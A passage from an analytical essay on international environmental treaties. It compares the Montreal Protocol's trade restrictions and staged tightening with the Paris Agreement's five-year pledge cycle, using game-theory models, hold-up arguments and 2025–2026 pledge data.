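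### How much the trade restrictions explain

The best evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked comes from the dates on which countries ratified it. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models ratification as a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, and membership becomes more attractive over time. One country's ratification can make others more eager to join, so that they ratify sooner than they otherwise would, or more inclined to free ride, so that they wait. Wagner used the actual dates to estimate which effect was stronger. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary of the result, early ratifications caused others because of the trade restrictions.

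A tipping point would produce that result, while the opposite happens in the basic model. But countries can also ratify at about the same time because they have read the same scientific report or because substitutes have become cheaper for all of them. Wagner's estimate depends on how well the model behind it separates these influences from countries' effects on each other. It also measures when countries joined, not whether they accepted deeper cuts.

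The OECD is more cautious. It considers the contribution of the trade measures hard to isolate, because governments used several policies at once to widen membership and stop industry from relocating.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives other reasons for the treaty's success. The danger was easy to explain, scientists agreed on the cause, and reasonable substitutes existed. Most countries also expected the benefits of acting to exceed the costs. For some influential states this was true even if they acted alone, so they had no reason to free ride. In Harstad's model, x measures only what a country does beyond its own interest. If much of the CFC phase-out was in the interest of the largest users, the treaty had less to enforce than one would expect from the number of members.

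Barrett accepts much of this and calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, partly because ozone loss harmed every country. But these advantages can't fully explain why countries that used few CFCs joined, since they would have benefited from a healthier ozone layer even if they hadn't.

Countries with 82% of world consumption were already members in 1989, a year before the first import ban, although they knew the ban was coming. The trade restrictions therefore probably explain why the remaining countries joined better than they explain why the largest users signed.

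The restrictions were also easier to apply to CFCs than they would be to many other things. Customs officers can identify a drum of CFCs or a refrigerator that contains them. Governments considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Their technical experts advised against it in 1993 because some of these products carried no detectable trace of the chemical, and testing the rest would have cost far more than it was worth.

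## How gradual steps and expected reviews change behaviour

Trade restrictions and payments influence whether a country joins a treaty on its present terms. Under an agreement that starts weak, governments and companies also expect the terms to change, and act on that expectation before the next meeting. A government may take a small first step because it hopes others will follow with larger ones. It may also delay investing in clean technology because other governments may ask more of it once it has the equipment.

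### Testing a partner at low stakes

A government that doubts its partners can limit its losses by risking little at first. Hua and Watson (2022) model this with two players in *Starting Small in Project Choice*. Each year, the first player chooses how much to stake, and the second either cooperates or betrays. If the second player cooperates, both gain an amount equal to the stake. Betrayal ends the relationship, leaves the first player with a loss, and gives the second x times the stake, where x is known only to the second player.

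Suppose both players value a gain next year at 80% of the same gain now. Permanent cooperation is then worth five years of gains, so the first player can trust a partner whose x is below 5. A partner whose x is 10 will betray eventually, and the first player wants that to happen while the stake s is small. Betraying now brings the partner 10s. Waiting a year brings s from cooperation, plus a later betrayal worth 8 times next year's stake after the 80% discount. The partner therefore betrays now if the stake will grow by less than 12.5%, and waits if it will grow by more.

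For this reason, the stake in Hua and Watson's model starts small and rises gradually to its maximum. Cooperation is possible in the model whatever the mix of trustworthy and untrustworthy partners. Joel Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar result when both sides are unsure of each other, however pessimistic they are. In a summary of the research, Watson gives the example of arms treaties, where countries rarely agree on huge reductions quickly because a country that disarmed while the other cheated would face disaster.

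Steps can also be too small. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, had pairs of strangers play two rounds of a game in which each could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. Pairs earned most when about 40% of the stakes were in the first round and 60% in the second. Players who could propose the split moved towards this one and earned more with it than players assigned the same split by a computer. When the first round was much smaller, players gave up so little by cooperating that their partners learned almost nothing from it.

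The 40% figure won't carry over from a two-round game to diplomacy, but the reason for it probably will. The Vienna Convention limited no chemicals, so a government that complied with it gave little sign of whether it would close a factory. Distrust explains weak starts better in arms control than in the ozone talks, where reluctant governments seem to have worried more about costs than about cheating.

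### Steps that nobody can take back

Gradual steps can help even when partners know each other's motives perfectly. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Countries that destroy weapons or scrap fishing boats are in roughly this position. They can't easily go back on what they have done, which also means they can punish a cheat only by refusing to go further.

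In one of their examples, each country's yearly payoff is

other country's level − (own level)²/2

and each values next year at 80% of this year. The best level for both is 1, which gives each country 0.5 a year, or 2.5 in total once later years are discounted. Suppose they agree to go there in a single exchange. A country that does nothing while the other keeps its word gets 1 every year at no cost, worth 5 in total. Both countries can work this out, so the exchange fails.

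A staged exchange can succeed. The most ambitious schedule that both will follow starts at 0.4 and continues by the rule

next level = 0.4 + (present level)²/1.6

The levels run 0.40, 0.50, 0.56, 0.59, 0.62 and continue towards 0.8. A country that refuses the first step while the other takes it gets 0.4 a year, worth 2 in total. Following the whole schedule is also worth 2, so a country gains nothing by cheating. The countries obtain four-fifths of the value of full cooperation, whereas the single exchange would have given them none.

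The countries never reach the best level, because near it another joint step brings almost no net gain, while the country taking it could still avoid a substantial burden by stopping. The example also assumes that each country sees what the other has done before the next step, and that no step is known to be the last. If the countries knew which step was the last, neither would take it, because no reward would follow. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier step, so cooperation would never begin.

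Gradual steps also work only if countries are patient enough. Suppose each unit contributed to a joint project costs the giver 1 and eventually benefits each of two countries by 0.6. In this case, they cooperate only if they value a benefit next year at more than two-thirds of the same benefit this year. Otherwise they contribute nothing, however small the steps. If they value it at 80%, each can start with a sixth of its full contribution and make every later step five-sixths as large as the one before.

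Economists disagree about how well stages work when contributions are sunk, meaning they can't be recovered. In Anat Admati and Motty Perry's *Joint Projects Without Commitment*, partners take turns contributing, and some worthwhile projects never get finished. The result is efficient if partners instead make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. The ozone negotiators did something similar when they required a minimum level of participation before the Protocol took effect. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, however, Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews find that patient participants with similar preferences can essentially complete a project over many rounds.

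The later CFC cuts, however, don't fit the staged model well. In the model, steps shrink and stop short of the best level, but governments went from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out in a single revision of the ozone treaty. Cheaper substitutes and worse news about the ozone layer explain this jump much better than a gradual exchange of concessions does.

### The country that invests first

Lockwood and Thomas find that countries lose less from gradualism when they can take steps more often, which seems to favour frequent reviews. But the hold-up problem is a reason to be wary of frequent reviews. States invest too little before a negotiation because those that have invested are asked to give more.

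Suppose countries A and B are about to negotiate limits that will allow them a total of 100 units of fossil energy. If neither has clean technology, they get 50 each. But suppose A has already built 40 units of renewable capacity at a cost of 24, and a unit of energy is worth 1. The two countries then have 140 units to use. Since they are otherwise alike, they agree on 70 each, so A gets a fossil allowance of only 30 and B gets 70. Each country has gained 20 units of energy, but A spent 24 and B spent nothing, so A regrets investing.

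A government that foresees this will not build the capacity, even though it would produce 40 units of energy at a cost of 24. If ten countries were negotiating instead of two, A would keep only a tenth of the benefit. If the countries had fixed their allowances at 50 each beforehand, A would have kept all of it.

In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, Harstad (2016) finds that short agreements can leave every country worse off than no treaty at all. Countries invest less, partly because of future bargaining and partly because they expect the group to reduce the damage anyway. The danger is greatest when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting.

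There is less evidence that this happens in practice. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions on emissions argued that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. The ozone treaty also penalized early action to some extent, since countries that had already given up CFC sprays still had to halve their remaining use.

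Yet research on CFC substitutes rose sharply after 1987, when everyone knew that governments would soon review the limits. I think there are two main reasons. Companies did most of the research, and they could sell a substitute abroad whatever allowance their own government received. And once governments were discussing a complete phase-out, no permanent allowance was left to divide, so a country that had invested had less to fear from the bargaining. The hold-up problem should be more serious for greenhouse gases, because countries will be negotiating over unequal shares for decades.

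### How long a commitment should last

A long commitment protects investors, but governments that make one may discover that they chose the wrong limits. Harstad finds that the best length is shorter when the future is more uncertain and longer when the hold-up problem destroys more valuable investment. A rough version of the calculation, which ignores discounting, is

average yearly cost = H/T + vT/4

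Here T is the length of the commitment in years, H is the investment lost each time an agreement nears its end, and v measures how much harm a year's unexpected events do by making the limits wrong. The cost is lowest when

T = 2√(H/v)

In an invented example where H is 100 and v is 4, the best length for a commitment is ten years. It falls to five years if v rises to 16, and increases to twenty if H rises to 400 while v stays at 4. The example shows why governments might want short commitments while the science is unsettled and longer ones later. In 1987 governments had good reason to expect surprises about ozone, and one came within six months.

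Governments could avoid the trade-off by writing a formula into the treaty that changes the limits automatically in response to verified measurements. They could then commit indefinitely. Such a formula is hard to write when governments can all see that conditions have changed but can't prove it in a form the treaty recognizes.

Harstad also finds that shorter agreements should have tighter limits, which is awkward for the start-weak strategy. Countries hold back investment as the next negotiation approaches, and only a demanding limit will make up for this. A limit that is both weak and soon to expire gives them little reason to invest.

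### What happens if the next talks fail

The hold-up problem is smaller if the old limits stay in force until governments agree on new ones. The old limits are then the default if the talks fail, and they affect who needs a deal most.

Suppose A and B each have a default allowance of 20 units. If the talks fail, A can manage because its 40 units of renewable capacity bring its total energy to 60 units. B has no renewable capacity and would have only 20, so it needs a new deal badly and has to offer A good terms. Both countries can foresee this, so each has a reason to invest in renewables. If the default were 80 units each, B could be comfortable without building anything and would lose little by refusing a tighter limit.

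Harstad concludes that governments should set the default tighter than the limits they expect to need, then loosen it together once they have invested. In the model, this procedure can produce the best possible result, though repeatedly promising deep cuts and then relaxing them might look to an outsider like a loss of nerve.

The strongest theoretical case for a strict-first agreement is that existing terms stay in force if later talks fail, which favours the governments that prefer those terms. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 50% limit would have remained if the London talks had failed, which suited governments that opposed deeper cuts. Once the phase-out dates were agreed, the default favoured governments that wanted strict limits.

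Strict defaults are hard to get signed, and they work only if governments believe they will apply when talks fail. A country has little reason to prepare if it expects everyone to agree to loosen the defaults whether or not it invests, and a country that finds them intolerable can withdraw. Harstad's analysis of defaults leaves out both problems because it assumes that the limits are binding and the group of countries is fixed.

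### A short agreement as a threat

The prospect of an unattractive short agreement may persuade countries to join a long one. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Harstad and Battaglini, 2014) models a treaty whose members choose how long it will last. If every country they expect has joined, they sign a long agreement and avoid the hold-up problem. If one stays out, they may sign a short agreement so that they can soon try again to include it. Under the short agreement, members invest little and pollute more, which also hurts the country that stayed out. This makes joining more attractive, so members never have to sign the short agreement.

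The effect can be large. In the basic participation model, at most three countries join. Under Harstad's formulas, with countries valuing the next period at 90% of the present one, up to 21 can join if the cost of adding clean technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy. If it rises twice as steeply, the limit drops to four, because the loss of investment no longer hurts an outsider enough to make it join.

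The threat also has to be credible, and it may not be when a treaty is very large. One more member would add little, so the existing members may prefer to sign a long agreement without the missing country. Harstad also cites Eichner and Kollenbach, who find that the coalition is small again when they change the timing so that short agreements cause no hold-up problem.

Long commitments may not be essential. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Karp and Sakamoto in which an effective agreement can still emerge when countries can't make long commitments but can discuss what would follow if they reopened negotiations.

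The ozone negotiators could not make much use of the threat to let their agreement lapse, because its limits had no expiry date. They relied on trade restrictions to pressure outsiders instead. An agreement that lasts until governments replace it gives investors more security, but its members cannot let it lapse to bring a missing country back to negotiations.

### Producing more before the limits

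Expected limits can also lead companies to produce more now. They may build up stocks to sell once supply is short. If future allowances depend on past production, a government has a reason to let production rise before the baseline year.

The ozone negotiators avoided much of this problem in developed countries by choosing 1986 as the baseline year, which had ended before they signed the treaty. They were less careful with developing countries, whose CFC limits depended on their average consumption in 1995–97, up to ten years after the signing. These countries could gain a larger allowance by using more CFCs in the meantime. The treaty limited this gain by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person.

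World totals don't show how much companies responded. Emissions of ozone-depleting substances peaked in 1987, so there was no lasting worldwide surge after the signing, but emissions don't include chemicals that companies produced and stored. The totals for HFCs are also ambiguous. Most developing countries' baselines under the Kigali Amendment depend partly on consumption in 2020–22, and world consumption peaked in 2023, a year before their first limits. Some of these countries may have been building up their baselines or stocks, but demand for cooling was growing quickly anyway.

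Setting the baseline at a fixed past year removes the incentive to inflate production, but it rewards the countries that had polluted most. It also protects countries that cut early after that year, since their cuts don't reduce their allowance. If governments reset the baseline at each review, they bring back the incentive to produce more and the hold-up problem.

### Who wants the next limit

A first agreement can also change which companies and workers would gain from a second. Trade economists have studied this closely because governments reduced tariffs in stages even though they could easily have raised them again. Chisik (1998) argues that the first tariff cuts lead companies to specialize and build factories suited to a particular trading partner. These companies would lose heavily if the relationship broke down, so governments can sustain lower tariffs than before. In other models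 that Lockwood and Thomas describe, fewer people would gain from a return to higher tariffs because workers have left protected industries and lost the skills they used there, or because exporters have become more efficient with practice.

A weak environmental limit can have the same effect if companies respond with investments that become more valuable when the limit tightens. Hoechst and DuPont had less reason to defend CFCs once they had committed to leaving the business, and a faster phase-out would bring customers to their substitutes sooner.

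The opposite happens when companies can meet the first limit with a technology that the second would ban. This is why HCFC producers lobbied for late deadlines. A production quota can create similar opposition without any new technology. If it halves supply, the price rises, and companies with quotas earn extra profit on what they still sell, which they would lose under a complete ban.

Countries can acquire such interests as well. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models partial agreements that can grow into a global one, mainly using the example of linked carbon markets. When members of a new agreement divide its gains, they use the arrangements already in place as the baseline. A country that sells many permits in a small market may therefore resist a global market that admits a competitor. Heitzig proves that a global agreement lasts once countries reach it. They are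 certain to reach it if their disputes over how to divide the gains are small compared with each country's share of the total gain. Heitzig leaves open whether more than three patient countries with larger disputes could keep forming and dissolving partial agreements forever. The model assumes that countries can make side payments of any size, which makes agreement easier than it is in practice.

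Negotiators can reduce this kind of resistance by announcing the final limits early. A binding end date for HCFCs, set in 1990, would have given companies notice before they built more HCFC factories. But it might also have slowed the replacement of CFCs, as producers warned at the time.

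## The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle of pledges

Governments first approached climate change much as they had approached ozone. They signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol set binding limits for 37 industrialized countries and the European Community, but none for developing countries.

The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind a few months before the Kyoto talks, so American ratification was never likely. Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and its withdrawal took effect just before the first period ended, so it never faced the penalty for missing its limit. In 2012 governments agreed on a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused to take new ones, and the remaining limits covered only about 15% of world emissions. Unlike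 an adjustment to the ozone controls, the new limits needed ratification, and they did not come into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their first limits, some by buying credits abroad and some because their heavy industry had collapsed when communism fell. The treaty's bigger problem was that it covered too few emissions and its members had no way to make it cover more.

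In 2009, governments meeting in Copenhagen failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol and wrote down voluntary pledges instead. In Paris in 2015, they made such pledges the rule. Harstad contrasts Kyoto's top-down bargaining with the bottom-up pledge and review of Paris. In his model, modest pledges attract more members, and nearly every country did join the Paris Agreement. But he cautions that we can't learn much just from observing two climate treaties.

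### How the cycle works

Each government writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The plan usually includes a target for national emissions in a particular year. Many developing countries add a conditional target, which they promise to meet only if they receive money or other help. The treaty's ratchet is the expectation in Article 4 that each new plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last one and reflect the country's highest possible ambition.

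Between plans, governments report every two years on their emissions and progress. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026. Every five years, governments also hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined effort with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The stocktake does not assess individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with an agreement to transition away from fossil fuels, and the second will end in 2028.

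Governments are then supposed to use the result in their next plans. According to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), they must submit the plans 9 to 12 months before the relevant annual conference, so that the secretariat has time to add them up and everyone can see the total. A government can also strengthen its plan at any time without waiting for the others.

### What governments are bound to do

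The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it makes only some parts of this cycle compulsory. A government must submit a plan, report on it, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it does not have to meet the plan's target. Lawyers disagree about how binding the ratchet is, because Article 4 states that each plan "will" go beyond the last, whereas the treaty's firm obligations use "shall".

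In the last hours of the Paris conference, American negotiators insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in a clause on developed countries' emissions targets. A binding target might have needed the Senate's consent, which President Obama could not have obtained. Without one, he could join on his own authority, but joining that way also made it easy for a later president to leave.

The treaty's compliance committee can't punish anyone. In July 2025, however, the International Court of Justice advised that governments must make their best efforts in setting their pledges, and that the pledges must together be capable of meeting the temperature goal. The opinion isn't binding, but it gives lawyers in national courts a stronger argument against a government whose pledge is plainly weak.

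### Three rounds of pledges

Governments have now made three rounds of pledges. The table uses UNEP's estimates of what would happen if they met them in full. The tonnages include all greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

| Round | Plans submitted | Emissions under the pledges | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nearly all countries by the end of the Paris conference | 54–56 billion tonnes in 2030 | 3–3.5°C |
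| 2020–21 | 75 parties by the deadline, 121 nine months later | About 7.5% lower in 2030 than under the earlier pledges | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 13 parties by the deadline, 163 twenty-one months later | About 54–55 billion tonnes in 2030 and 50–52 billion in 2035 | 2.6°C |

In the second round, just under half of the new plans would have led to lower 2030 emissions than the same country's previous plan. Some governments submitted the same target again. Brazil kept its percentage cut but raised the base-year figure, which allowed it to emit more than before. Nothing in the treaty could prevent this, but a later government restored the old level. Getting on course for 2°C would have required the new plans to cut projected 2030 emissions by 30%, four times as much as they did.

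The third round of pledges was due in February 2025. By the end of September, governments had submitted 64 plans covering only about 30% of world emissions, according to IISD's *Ahead of COP 30 UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs*. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* gives UNEP's count for the same date as 60 parties with 63% of emissions. UNEP probably included targets that large emitters such as China had announced but not formally submitted. The late submissions weakened the review because the UNFCCC had to model the missing pledges in its report to that year's conference.

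Most of the other pledges have since arrived. Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026) reports that the UNFCCC's newest synthesis covers 127 plans from 154 parties, received by 31 August 2026. There are fewer plans than parties because the European Union and its 27 members share one. The pledges would cut emissions to 6% below their 2019 level by 2035, or 9% if countries also met their conditional targets, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Pathways that keep warming below 2°C require a 37% cut by then, and those for 1.5°C require 60%.

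UNEP measures from 2025 instead. Its summary, reproduced in the blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (Desdemona Despair, 2026), estimates that full implementation would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. UNEP's figures look better than the UNFCCC's largely because emissions rose after 2019, so UNEP starts from a higher level. The comparable cuts needed to stay below 2°C are 11% by 2030 and 24% by 2035.

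In the table's first row, from 2015, UNEP expected emissions of 54–56 billion tonnes in 2030 if governments kept their pledges. In the last row, eleven years and two rounds of pledges later, the figure is almost the same, which is perhaps the table's most discouraging result. The match is partly a coincidence, because UNEP has revised its data and the United States has dropped out, but the new pledges haven't visibly lowered the total for 2030.

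It's harder to say how many countries raised their targets in the third round, because most of the new targets are for 2035 instead of 2030. A country whose emissions are already falling can pledge lower emissions for a later year without doing anything extra. A better test is whether a target requires larger emissions cuts than existing policies will deliver. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that current policies would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and that meeting every 2030 and 2035 target would lead to 2.6°C. Where a government's target is weaker than its policies, the second estimate uses the policies. On these estimates, the pledges have very little depth.

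### Separating pledges from technology and method

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but new pledges are only one of the reasons. UNEP's estimates for 2024 and 2025 show how small their share can be. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected warming under full implementation fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C in a single year, a drop of about 0.3°C. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of it, and the coming American withdrawal was about to cancel another 0.1°C:

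0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1°C

That 0.1°C is all that was left for new pledges and policies across the whole world, and rounding could easily remove half of it.

The next estimate, from UNEP in October 2026, was worse, at 2.6°C of warming with full implementation and 2.8°C under current policies, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. The UNFCCC's projected emissions cut for 2035 also shrank, from 10% to 6%. Muser Press says this is because the UNFCCC replaced modelled plans with real ones and stopped counting the United States.

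In 2026 UNEP also changed the path against which it measures pledges. On the old path, warming barely exceeded 1.5°C, and such a path no longer exists. The new path allows warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C before it returns to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The gap between the new path and the pledges, including conditional ones, is 16 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with 25 billion if UNEP had kept the old path. The difference of nine billion tonnes comes from the change of path, not from action by governments.

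Over the longer period, the biggest change has been in policies. In December 2015, Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C of warming under existing policies and 2.7°C if governments met their pledges. In the eleven years since, it has lowered its estimate for policies by 0.9°C and its estimate for near-term pledges by 0.1°C. The group has also revised its data and methods, so the 0.1°C change isn't meaningful, but the revisions probably don't explain all of the 0.9°C. Governments now seem to have policies that roughly match what they pledged at the start.

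Defenders of the Paris Agreement can fairly say that pledges are meant to encourage stronger climate policies, but the effect of the five-year cycle is hard to separate from that of cheaper clean energy. German subsidies and Chinese factories were already driving down the price of solar panels well before 2015. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Neither finding shows that governments adopted those policies because of the cycle. Dugoua could study the ozone treaty's effect by comparing CFC substitutes with similar chemicals that the treaty didn't affect. A similar comparison is difficult for Paris because almost every country joined, which leaves no good comparison group.

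Stiell (2026), the head of the UNFCCC, says in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that without UN climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if countries implement their pledges. The draft conference text in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) is more careful and attributes the 4°C figure to "some projections" from before the agreement. The difference between the two figures includes warming that cheaper technology and national politics would have prevented anyway.

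### The American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted until February 2021, when the country rejoined under President Biden. The second, under President Trump, took effect on 27 January 2026 and removed a pledge to cut American emissions by 61–66% from their 2005 level by 2035.

Climate Action Tracker calculates that dropping the US pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. This figure covers only the effect of the lost promises. The administration had already abandoned the policies needed to keep them, and would probably have done so even if the US had stayed in the treaty.

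In the game-theory models described earlier, other members reduce their contributions when one leaves. Paris pledges don't adjust automatically like that, and governments kept submitting plans despite the withdrawal. The number of plans rose from 64 to 163 in the fourteen months after September 2025, and most of the new ones came shortly before the withdrawal took effect or after it.

It may still have weakened the plans. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together in 2014, which helped persuade other governments to announce theirs before Paris. In September 2025 China pledged to cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, a target many analysts considered easy to meet. Nobody can know whether China would have offered more to a cooperative American government. Climate Action Tracker also lists Canada and New Zealand among the countries rolling back their policies, but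 both have domestic reasons for doing so.

The treaty imposed no direct penalty on the United States for leaving. The country kept its trade with every member, and it benefits from their emissions cuts as much as before.

### The failure in Antalya

The third-round plans were due in time for the annual conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. The next conference ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026. Its hosts proposed an overall agreement, the Antalya Pact, which collapsed in the final hours. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected a text that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted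 the pact despite its weak provisions on finance.

The pact would not have tightened anyone's target. An earlier draft only urged governments that had not submitted a plan to submit one as soon as possible. Governments also failed to agree on guidance for what a pledge should contain. This failure drew less notice but may matter more, because the guidance could have made the next round of pledges easier to compare and harder to inflate. The item moved automatically to the next conference, along with a programme for raising ambition on emissions cuts and a discussion of how the UNFCCC makes decisions.

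Governments in the climate talks have never agreed on voting rules for such decisions, so they depend on consensus, and a reluctant group knows that nobody can outvote it, even on procedure. The ozone negotiators also relied on consensus, but they could fall back on a vote.

Some governments therefore act outside the formal talks. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a goal for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035. This goal, like the pledges, is not binding.

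### The case for pledges and the case against

The Paris Agreement's most obvious advantage is its breadth. Kyoto set no emissions limits for China or India, while under Paris both submit plans and report on them. Nathaniel Keohane, president of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, argues in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (about 2021) that the agreement can also work through expectations, because governments have to set targets, others monitor them, and falling short becomes visible.

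Domestic courts can also enforce targets that are not enforceable internationally. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court struck down part of the country's climate law because it left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030. Parliament had written the Paris temperature goal into that law, and the judges relied on it. Within months the government raised its 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%.

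The political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer argued in a 2016 paper that negotiators had secured the agreement by accepting vague obligations and wide discretion, which would tempt many governments to do less. They thought the result would depend on whether domestic groups that wanted action could use the agreement as leverage, and on whether rich countries would pay poorer ones. Germany had an independent court and a strong green movement, but many of the largest emitters lack one or both.

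The economists Jean Tirole and Christian Gollier criticized the pledges more harshly in 2015. They argued that countries would make pledges nobody could compare, and that a country might even gain by keeping its emissions high, since it could then demand more compensation in a later, more serious negotiation. The second argument is another example of the hold-up problem. They wanted governments to agree on a common carbon price, with penalties for those that failed to apply it. Such a treaty would be much deeper than Paris, but neither economist could point to a large group of governments ready to sign it.

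Barrett and Dannenberg tested pledge and review in the laboratory shortly before the Paris conference. Players had to put enough poker chips into a common pot to avoid a catastrophe, without knowing exactly how many chips it would take. They agreed on a group target, made individual pledges, and then contributed. When players could review one another's pledges, they set higher targets and promised more, but they contributed hardly any more than without a review.

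Climate Action Tracker's figures show that pledges stalled while policies improved, whereas in the experiment promises grew but effort didn't. Unlike the experiment's participants, governments answer to voters and courts, and their costs fall over ten years. The experiment is better evidence on a narrower point, since it suggests that embarrassment alone mostly doesn't make people pay for a shared benefit.

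### Part by part against the ozone treaty

| | Ozone | Climate under Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the commitment | Governments jointly | Each government for itself |
| Who can tighten it | A meeting of the parties, by a two-thirds vote if necessary | Only the government that made it |
| What non-members lose | Trade in the controlled chemicals with members | Nothing under the treaty |
| Who pays | Richer members, through one fund with fixed shares | Richer members, through many channels and without fixed shares |
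| Producers | A few chemical companies | Thousands of companies and many state-owned ones |
| Substitutes | Worked for nearly every use within about a decade | Cheap for most new electricity, harder for steel, aviation and farming |

The first two rows show why a review means something so different in each treaty. At an ozone review, a government that wanted stricter limits could ask others to accept them together, and its own companies would face no disadvantage once everyone had agreed. At a climate stocktake, it can only strengthen its own plan and hope others do the same. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that companies at a Montreal side event on alternatives to CFCs disclosed almost nothing before the signing. Afterwards, they found they could do much more than they had expected. Companies are unlikely to discover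 this when a government sets its pledge at a level its industry already finds comfortable.

Some trade pressure to cut emissions exists outside the treaty. The EU charges a levy on imports such as steel and cement, based on the carbon emitted in making them. The levy rewards cleaner production, but it gives countries no added reason to stay in the Paris Agreement because it applies to members and non-members alike. Developing countries objected to it in Antalya as a unilateral measure.

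The climate effort involves far more money than the ozone effort. Muser Press reports that climate finance of all kinds averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, much of it private spending on renewable power, electric vehicles and heat pumps. But the Paris Agreement does not tie that money to a bargain like the ozone treaty's. Barrett gives the example of India, which had planned to expand its use of CFCs but joined the ozone treaty in 1992 as its potential trading market shrank and members offered to help pay for the change. In 2015 India announced plans to double its coal production, and other countries offered it no comparable deal to choose something else.

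CFC and fossil fuel producers differ in number and, more importantly, in what they stand to lose. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company was well placed to sell the replacements. An oil company earns most of its money from oil, and Barrett doubts that it has any advantage in solar power. The political scientist Jessica Green thinks this is the main obstacle, and that fossil fuel companies' capture of domestic politics explains the slow progress better than free riding does. The two explanations support each other, because a government under pressure from its own industry will find it convenient to wait for other countries to act.

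The last row has changed most since 2015. According to Stiell, more than 90% of new renewable power projects now generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels would. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from burning coal, oil and gas still rose in 2025. Clean electricity met all the growth in world demand for power that year, according to Climate Action Tracker, so it mostly added to fossil power and replaced little of it. With CFCs, a legal limit forced the old product out as substitutes came in. Cheap substitutes plainly help a great deal, but the continued rise in emissions is some evidence against the popular view that they would have solved the ozone problem without the limits.

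Barrett would keep the Paris Agreement and add smaller treaties for single industries, modeled on the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. Each treaty would involve fewer producers, and its members could restrict trade in a product that customs officers can recognize.

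## How often weak first agreements grow stronger

The ozone treaty became strict within five years, while climate pledges under the Paris Agreement have barely strengthened in eleven. A negotiator can't predict from two cases how the next weak agreement will develop, and scholars have written far more about weak agreements that grew stronger than about those that didn't.

This can badly distort the record. Suppose governments sign 100 weak agreements and 20 of them grow strong. If researchers write detailed histories of 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, a reader will find 18 successes and 8 failures. About 70% of the agreements the reader finds will have grown strong, compared with 20% of all those signed.

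Even a full count would be hard to interpret. Governments tend to start weak on problems where they disagree or don't care much, and later talks on those problems are also more likely to fail. So a treaty may stay weak because the problem was hard, rather than because it started weak. A few researchers have reduced the bias towards successes by starting from long lists of treaties.

### Fifty environmental treaties

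In the 1990s some international lawyers argued that taking part in a treaty gradually changes what governments want. They recommended including nearly every country, starting with soft commitments, requiring near-unanimity for decisions, and dealing with violations by negotiation instead of penalties.

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) tested this advice on 50 environmental agreements from a UN register, all in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen had all four recommended features when governments signed them. Another seven began with much stronger enforcement and admitted more countries over time.

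Downs and two colleagues scored each treaty's depth by comparing members' behaviour at the signing with later published accounts of the treaty's effects. The median strongly enforced agreement was 53% deeper than the median soft one. Nearly a third of the soft agreements, presumably four of the fourteen, seemed to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members, which matters because small groups of countries can agree on deep cuts more easily. Membership of the strongly enforced treaties grew by an average of 308%, which would take a treaty from ten members to about forty. Downs developed the argument with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in a 2000 article on what they called the transformational model of treaty design.

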